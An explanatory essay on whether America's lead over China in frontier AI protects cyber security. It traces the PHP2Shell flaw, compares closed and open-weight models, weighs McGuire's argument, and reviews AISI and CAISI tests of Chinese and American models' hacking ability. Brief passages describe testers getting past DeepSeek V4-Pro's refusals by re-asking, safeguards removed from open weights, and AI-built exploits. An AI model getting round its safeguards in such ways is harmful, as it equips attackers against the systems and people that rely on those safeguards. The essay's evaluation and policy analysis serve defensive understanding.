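# Does the US lead over China in frontier AI protect cyber security, and does racing to keep it raise risk?

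## Software flaws, hacking and frontier AI: what the dispute is about

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can read and write computer code, and in 2026 some became good enough at it to find security flaws in widely used software and use them to break in with little human help. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies reach the same level some months later. The dispute is about whether this lead protects cyber security and whether racing to keep it raises risk.

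Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, claims in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* that the computer systems of America and its allies will be secure only if the United States keeps the largest possible lead over China in AI. The opposing claim is that racing for such a lead pushes companies to cut safety testing, which makes accidents and misuse more likely. Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than one would without a rival. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how software flaws are found and fixed.

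### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as running commands on a stranger's server. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to attack a system. Two vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, are a good example because PHP's maintainers have documented most of what happened. The press calls them PHP2Shell.

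*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes a flaw that a developer noticed in 2024 while repairing something else. PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. Nobody could show how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party add-ons, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays for much of the work on PHP, calls the delay a structural failure.

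On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over servers through the same flaw. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, independently reported the same root cause that day. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that Calif's team had used AI to build its exploits. Since two friendly teams reported the flaw on the same day, a hostile team could plausibly have found it soon after.

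Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker privately and withhold the details while the maker prepares a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Under the usual terms, described in the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. PHP's developers took 71 days, and by the end they were working weekends and around the clock. The plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts first, to protect much of the web before the flaws became public. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. The patches came out the next day.

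A patch protects only those who install it. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that over 22.6 million PHP installations reachable from the internet were still potentially affected on 30 October.

An attacker can strike at several points along this path. A flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know about it, which means no fix exists and hardly anyone is watching for it. Attackers may have used a zero-day in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, for up to 64 days before its patch in April 2026, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Between the private report and the patch, details of the flaw can leak or someone else can find it. Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaw on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Arghire's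 *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Whittaker suspects that they were skilled and had either stolen the details or worked them out themselves.

Publishing the patch gives attackers a further opening, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what was wrong. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. After WordPress, the website-building software, patched a serious flaw in July 2026, the first attacks began an hour and a half later (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*).

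The PHP flaw did less damage than many had feared. Attempts to exploit it multiplied soon after the patch, but most attempts fail. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks across the internet, had seen at least six succeed by 29 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The most serious report came from Dream, another security firm, which said that a suspected Chinese group had carried out a targeted operation, combining the PHP exploit with a Linux flaw to take full control of firewalls, and had got into servers affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. The count of 25 servers in its title and the attribution to China both come from Dream.

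### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet, so the developer can monitor what people ask, block some requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it.

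Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital or a small company run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and lets researchers study how it works. But no one can take the weights back once they are published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, which run where no one can monitor them. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

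This difference leads to the idea of a preparation window, the time between defenders getting a capability and their adversary getting it. The strongest hacking models have so far been closed. Defenders with access to these models can look for and repair flaws before an open-weight model of similar ability appears. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, that gap was four to seven months. Once the open-weight model appears, both Chinese intelligence and ransomware gangs anywhere in the world can use it.

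### Why the same ability serves attack and repair

Carlini and colleagues, who work at the American AI company Anthropic, describe how they search for software flaws with the company's Claude models. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and give the model a short instruction that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to test for it, and writes a report with a demonstration exploit. A second copy of the model then checks whether the reported flaw is real and important. A criminal could follow the same steps and keep the report instead of sending it to the software's maker, as a defender would.

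Exploits help defenders sort dangerous flaws from harmless ones, even though a flaw can be fixed without one. The Anthropic team might have judged one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system unexploitable from reading the code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. The attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not cover that part of the program.

Still, finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* stresses, and an attack needs both. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly is therefore fairly safe to release. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early 2026, roughly fit that description. It found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked but almost never managed to build an exploit on its own.

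### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, closed that gap. Anthropic had both models try to exploit Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The thousand search runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. The company had not specifically trained the model to find or exploit flaws; the skill came with general improvement at coding and reasoning.

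*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to chain partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic said in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. By late May the project had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In October Anthropic made it part of a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

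Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model, but AISI's own tests broadly confirmed the jump. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in Linux but, after several thousand scans, had not turned any into a working remote attack. Some researchers doubt that the model is as special as its reputation suggests, as they can already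 find many of the same bugs without it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

OpenAI took a somewhat different route. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes hacking ability as "inherently dual-use", and on 14 April the company limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security workers. Later that month it released the stronger GPT-5.5 to everyone, with filters. AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. On 7 May OpenAI gave selected defenders of critical infrastructure a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

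OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. When asked to write an exploit for an already published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes it. When then asked to try the exploit on a live server, the defenders' version refuses, while GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. So the public already had access to a model with much the same skill, and whether attackers could use that skill depended on how well OpenAI's filters and identity checks worked. Neither safeguard would hold if the model's weights were public.

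### Who is involved

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi). All three Chinese companies have published the weights of leading models.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI, test models for dangerous abilities. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes AISI as a government directorate that researches advanced AI. OpenAI gave both bodies GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

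The adversaries American officials have most in mind are hacking groups that work for the Chinese state or with its support. In October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries described one such operation in the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). With help from a company, Integrity Technology Group, the hackers scanned the internet for weak systems, guessed passwords and stole emails from organisations around the world, including operators of American critical infrastructure. Of the eight vulnerabilities the advisory lists, the newest has a catalogue number from 2023 and five date from before 2020. The hackers did not need a frontier model to get in, because their victims had left old vulnerabilities unfixed for years. But in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia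 and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, not years, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

### The questions that decide between the claims

McGuire's claim treats each month of lead as a month for repairs. Whether that is right depends on several things that people can check, at least in part:

- How long is the lead in hacking ability, which may differ from the lead in AI generally?
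- Does having the better model help the defender more than the attacker?
- Can defenders use the time? PHP's developers needed ten weeks for one urgent repair, and millions of servers then still had to install it.
- Can the United States keep the lead from leaking away through theft, copying or chip sales, and could it make the lead longer?
- Do allies get any of the protection? American access rules have not always favoured them: in June 2026 Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, as Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, recounts. A commentary on interest.co.nz calls it naive to think that America can protect itself by securing only its own firms.

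The opposing claim, that racing raises risk, needs evidence too. It is easy to see why a company in a race might test less, but harder to show that companies have done so and that harm followed. A country or company that is well ahead could also use part of its lead to slow down and test more, in which case the lead would improve safety. There is some evidence from 2026 on whether those ahead in a race actually do this.

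## The argument that cyber security depends on the American lead

In a Financial Times article published less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, McGuire writes that the security of America and its allies "depends on maximising the US lead". People often conflate three claims here: that a lead helps security, that a lead is necessary for it, and, most boldly, that getting the largest possible lead should govern policy. Evidence for one claim may do little to support the others.

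### An older policy with a new reason

The wish for the largest possible lead is older than AI that can hack. American officials used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. President Biden's national security adviser abandoned that aim in a speech in September 2022. The United States, said Sullivan in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the administration put export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China. (Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or model access to foreign buyers.)

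McGuire worked on this policy at the National Security Council and explained the reasoning behind it on Mallaby's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). Officials expected AI to improve quickly as companies added computing power, and America and its allies controlled the supply of the best chips. Hacking was one concern, because McGuire expected whoever had the better AI to have the advantage in both attack and defence. Other concerns were battlefield decisions, military logistics, self-piloting weapons and economic growth. McGuire told Mallaby that a larger American lead is better than a smaller one.

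So Mythos Preview added a new and more urgent reason for an existing policy. That reason could still be sound even though the policy came first. Someone who rejects the argument from cyber security could also want a large lead for other reasons, but the rest of this section deals only with cyber security.

### The six premises

McGuire does not number the steps of the argument. Written out, there are six:

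1. The United States is ahead by a usable number of months. McGuire estimated about seven, perhaps slightly more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said three to six a little earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).
2. Whoever has the better model first can repair before others attack. An attacker with the better model could find unknown flaws in any system and overwhelm its defences, McGuire argues, but a defender who gets the model first can find and patch those flaws.
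3. Defenders will do so in time. McGuire treats seven months as the time available to harden all of America's digital infrastructure. Having the model is not the same as benefiting from it, Vivek Chilukuri objects in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), because many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the good practice of a decade ago.
4. The adversary cannot get the capability by another route. Hackers might steal an American model or get around the safeguards of a public one. Chinese companies might also copy its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
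5. Policy can lengthen the lead. McGuire thinks that tighter export controls could extend it to 18 months or more.
6. Allies share the protection.

The fifth premise takes up much of the article. McGuire wants Washington to stop all sales of AI chips to China, including older ones such as Nvidia's H200, and to require licences for large chip orders anywhere in the world, which would make smuggling harder. McGuire would also bar Chinese companies from renting controlled chips through the cloud and from using American AI models, and would end sales to China of machines for making advanced chips, including foreign-made machines that rely on American technology. McGuire argues that Chinese AI depends so heavily on these chips, models and machines that without them Chinese models would trail by years.

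In McGuire's view, defenders have to update their defences with each new model. A lead would therefore keep its value after defenders have fixed the flaws that today's best model can find, because a stronger model will probably find more, and a country that stays ahead gets a head start on fixing those too.

The article says very little about allies and mentions them mainly as suppliers. The advanced chipmaking tools that China cannot produce come from the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States. In 2024 the Dutch company ASML sold more deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, to China than to all other countries combined. McGuire's plan would therefore cost allied companies a lot of business, and the article does not explain what protection their countries would get in return. One answer is that a patch for widely used software protects a hospital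 in Rotterdam as well as one in Chicago, if both install it. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that such a patch also protects Chinese hospitals.

### What each conclusion needs

Suppose the American lead is L months, and the owner of a system needs R months from the day defenders get the stronger model to have its flaws found and the fixes installed. If R is larger than L, the system is exposed for R − L months to an adversary with the same ability. If R is smaller, the fixes are in place before the adversary gains that ability.

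Some invented examples show how a seven-month lead would affect different organizations. A bank that needs two months to install fixes would be safe, a hospital that needs twelve would be exposed for five months, and a water utility that never installs them would be exposed from the seventh month on. If the lead were 18 months instead, the hospital would also be safe and the utility's exposure would start eleven months later, but nothing would change for the bank.

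McGuire writes that every additional month means another bank, hospital or power grid secured. That is right if many owners will finish repairing their systems but need more than seven months. If most will either finish within seven months or never finish, a longer lead helps much less.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A lead helps | 1, 2 and 4, and 3 for at least some defenders | Nothing |
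| A lead is necessary | 1 to 4 | Without a lead, defenders cannot repair fast enough |
| The largest possible lead should govern policy | 1 to 5, with 3 still holding in the added months | An extra month of lead is worth its costs, and worth more than the same effort spent on faster repair |

Anyone who adds that allies are protected needs the sixth premise as well, whichever conclusion they draw.

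The claim that a lead is necessary requires the third premise to hold for defenders who are slow enough to need a head start of months but fast enough to finish within it. Some defenders surely fit that description. But evidence that defenders are patching faster, while it shows that they can use a lead, also weakens the claim that they need one, because faster defenders need less of a head start.

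To support its claim about the largest possible lead, McGuire's article would need to compare extending the lead with speeding up repairs, which it does not do. In the arithmetic, cutting the hospital's repair time by a month protects it as much as adding a month to the lead. Faster repair also helps against Russian intelligence and ransomware gangs, and it still works if China steals the model. However, a government could do both, because the two policies seldom compete for the same money. Export controls mostly cost companies sales, while patching takes staff and budgets.

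A bigger lead may also have drawbacks apart from the effect of racing on safety. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI. Mallaby argues that by treating China as the enemy, Washington may have lost a partner that could have helped keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replies that officials considered managing the technology jointly with China but rejected the idea because they thought it would be much riskier than a clear American advantage. They also thought Beijing would not cooperate in good faith, because it sees arms control as a trick that helped America win the Cold War.

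McGuire wants Washington to maximise its lead in AI and talk to Beijing about safety at the same time. McGuire's model is the Cold War, when the United States kept its technology away from the Soviet nuclear programme but eventually shared permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a warhead.

### Three imagined cases

#### A Chinese lab gets there first

In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had built a model as capable as Mythos Preview before any American company did. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to the model and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It thinks a government could put such a capability to use in weeks.

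This is a good reason not to fall behind. Every American system would be exposed while defenders waited for their own model, and then for as long as the repair took. But the example assumes China is ahead, so it doesn't show whether being level would be dangerous or whether an 18-month lead is much better than a seven-month one. The danger would also depend heavily on what the Chinese company did with the model. If it published the weights, American defenders would get them the same day, but so would criminals. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private, which makes its example more realistic.

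China is now in the position the US would be in if it lost its lead. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, complained in June 2026 that Americans could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems for flaws while the Chinese could not even get a glimpse of it. Zhou argued that China needs its own version as a deterrent and compared it to a nuclear weapon, as Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. China has therefore suffered no publicly known disaster from being second. This is only weak evidence that being second is safe, because a successful break-in can stay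 secret and Anthropic had chosen to give its model to defenders.

#### A two-year lead and no patches

Suppose that the United States is two years ahead but fixes none of the flaws. When Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview, they will find those flaws, and the much better American models available by then will not help an unpatched hospital. The lead delays the damage by two years, which is worth something, but does not prevent it.

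A lead might still deter attacks on a country that has not patched its systems. Anthropic writes that an overwhelming American advantage in AI would discourage aggression, and Zhou hopes that a Chinese Mythos would do much the same. If deterrence worked, the third premise would matter less, but this is a different argument and needs different evidence. Chinese state-linked hackers have kept breaking into American networks while the United States has led in AI, so a lead of the present size evidently does not stop them, and ransomware gangs have even less reason to care which country has the better model.

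Mallaby thinks a gap of three to six months hardly matters, because countries differ by more than that in how quickly they put AI to use. McGuire accepts that speed of use matters but thinks no advantage in speed could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. For cyber defence, McGuire's claim is true only if defenders eventually do the repairs.

Anthropic seems closer to Mallaby's view of short leads. In the paper's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and democracies have "no security advantages over China in AI, despite having developed the technology first". If a lead of a few months gives so little advantage, the first premise is doubtful today, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether policy can lengthen the lead.

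#### Level models and fast repair

Finally, suppose China and the United States have equally good models and American defenders install every fix within days. Attackers could still do harm in those days. After WordPress patched its flaw in July 2026, the first attacks came ninety minutes later. But the exposure would be far shorter than it is now, when even an urgent fix can take ten weeks to be ready to install. Developers could also run the model on new code before they ship it, which would give them a head start over attackers everywhere, even without a national lead.

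In this case cyber security would not depend on being ahead. McGuire could answer that no country can patch the computers in its hospitals and power stations in days, which is probably true for now. But then a lead is necessary only because repairs are slow, and governments and companies can speed them up.

### Who holds which version

McGuire holds the strongest version of this argument and has stuck to it. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, in the summer after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, McGuire estimated the American lead at six to eight months. McGuire again urged Washington to maximise it, this time mainly because a larger lead would give the United States time to regulate AI well.

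Anthropic wants the US to lead China by 12 to 24 months. Its case rests mostly on military power and the danger that the Chinese government will use AI for repression, but it also includes cyber security. To support the second premise, it cites Firefox, whose developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It also argues that having the best models is not enough, since a country that adopts slightly weaker ones faster could still come out ahead.

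Senator Jim Banks of Indiana likewise wrote after Mythos, in *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026), that the United States must "maintain and extend its lead", but he most wants America to be first to reach AI that can build better AI. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" but spoke in the same interview of balancing innovation against safety.

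The White House has acted on a more modest version of this argument. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, AI companies can choose to let the government examine their strongest hacking models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models count, and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren describes this as an attempt to engineer "a cybersecurity window of opportunity". The order does not mention China.

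A window policy, which gives defenders time to use the lead, assumes only that a lead helps, and it can conflict with maximising the lead. An earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days for a review meant to help defenders. Trump pulled that draft over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive with China, so the later version shortened the review.

Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the think tank where McGuire also works, accepts that China will get a model like Mythos sooner or later. In CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Ferren advises using the time before then to speed up patching and get AI tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. Ferren also supports tighter chip controls, so the two disagree mainly about what should come first. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*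 also emphasises repair, and urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

*The Cyber Gap*, by McGuire's CFR colleagues Ferren, Segal and Doshi, is further from his position, because none of its four main recommendations for countering Chinese hacking requires America to have the better model. The recommendations are a shared view of Chinese campaigns, tougher consequences for the attackers, more resilient networks and a rebuilt federal workforce.

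*Before parity* proposes "restrained advantage", under which the United States would try to delay China with chip controls but would not rush to exploit its lead. Whenever a new model crossed an agreed threshold of ability, defenders would get a period to catch up, and China would promise to do the same if it were ever ahead. Mythos could even check the code of selected Chinese companies, under Anthropic's supervision. McGuire, by contrast, wants to cut off all Chinese access to American models.

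### Who would profit

In its paper, Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and government support for exports of American AI. All three would help Anthropic's business by holding back Chinese competitors, protecting its models from copying or winning it customers abroad. The company published the paper on 14 May, while American and Chinese officials were discussing AI at a summit in Beijing. The timing was "no coincidence", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

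A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also says that the proposals in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, closely match the company's commercial interests. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company for holding its beliefs about China with more confidence than the facts allow.

Other companies also cite competition with China to argue for policies that suit them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google were among 25 companies that signed a letter against early restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that these would let China dominate the field. Nvidia also sells the chips that McGuire wants to keep out of China. Zhou, who says that China's security industry needs its own Mythos, runs a security company. McGuire has no AI model to sell, but he helped make the export controls that the article praises and proposes extending.

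The argument could still be right, and Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. But someone without a product to sell needs to check a company's estimates of the lead and of what its own model can do for defenders. Government testers in Britain and the United States have begun checking the length of the lead.

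## How far China is behind in hacking ability

People who say America leads China in AI may be comparing the best models each country's companies have released, the best models they have kept private, the computing power they own, or how much defenders and hackers use AI. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. Computing power affects how quickly models improve, but doesn't by itself find software flaws. Hackers can also succeed without a frontier model, as those described in the FBI's October advisory did.

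McGuire's first premise is that the United States is ahead by a usable number of months. Testing it requires comparing the best model American defenders can use with the best one Chinese government hackers can use, released or not, and no public test has done this. The preparation window opens when American defenders can use a model, so a stronger model that OpenAI has not yet shared adds little, except where OpenAI's own staff use it to look for flaws. The window closes when an adversary has the same ability, and Chinese intelligence may be able to use a Chinese company's model before its release. For a ransomware gang, the window usually closes later, when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

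Testers can only measure the models they can get access to, so the figures below all compare released models. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, but in its 2026 tests the open-weight models were Chinese and the closed ones American, so those tests also measured the gap between Chinese and American models.

### How a score becomes a number of months

To measure the gap, AISI gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, finds a closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between their release dates. This measure is imperfect because a company that spends two extra months testing its model before release will look two months slower than it is.

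CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then draws one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and the lag is the number of months between the lines.

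CAISI also publishes each model's ability as a point score, and every 200 extra points triple the model's odds of solving a task. In CAISI's spring 2026 test, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. So if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight

CAISI found V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek reported scores level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both sets of scores could be correct, since DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept two of them private, which makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test.

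But the eight-month figure covers five fields, which CAISI weighted equally, and hacking is only one of them. In mathematics, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every test, partly because both were close to full marks. The gap was wider in hacking, which CAISI tested with 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, where a model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, while CAISI estimated from a sample that V4 Pro would solve 32%.

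The size of the gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. In an earlier CAISI test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.

In July 2026 AISI published results for hacking alone. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the easiest of which a data analyst could probably solve and the hardest of which required more than ten years of security experience. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. The Chinese model was therefore two, five, eight or more than seven months behind, depending on who tested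 it and on what.

The strongest open-weight model in AISI's July tests was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and on the 32-step attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. A model may also fail partway through a long attack because it loses track of the job, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

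AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It may have been a little smaller than AISI measured, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas an attacker targeting a particular bank probably would.

The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts could make up for some difference in skill, but they won't help with a step that the model never gets past.

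### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains the widest gap in any of these tests.

The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a known vulnerability and must turn it into an exploit. It earns credit for each stage: reaching the flawed code and crashing it, reading and writing memory at will, controlling what the program does next, and running any code it likes, which lets an attacker take over the target.

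Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The institutes did not name the American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so nobody can use their release dates to express the gap in months.

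The 32-step attack gave a less lopsided result. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had finished it twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview three times, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The roughly three months between the first American success and the first Chinese one are a poor measure of the gap. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and by then the best American models were finishing six or seven attempts in ten.

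That month, Kimi K3 trailed the American models by more in hacking than in general ability. As a possible explanation, The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests.

### The gap held, and open models got more dangerous

Moonshot made up much of this ground in about three months. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on particular kinds of work.

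In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic has a more capable model, but that Mythos 5 represents the frontier of closed models as of June. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests.

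The two models attacked three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes how they differ:

- Doing Life is a small company network with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, and on average they reached steps 20 and 19.
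- In Doing Life Advanced the model starts outside with no password, and its only target is a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind it have their patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21.
- Zero Energy is the hardest network, and AISI planted no way in. Both models failed in all 12 of their attempts.

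Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

Three successes against two don't show that the Chinese model is better, and so few attempts could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. AISI also did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had done worst in July. The December result is therefore evidence only about attacks on small company networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could still be well behind at building a new exploit for Chrome.

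The two releases were about four and a half months apart, which is within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

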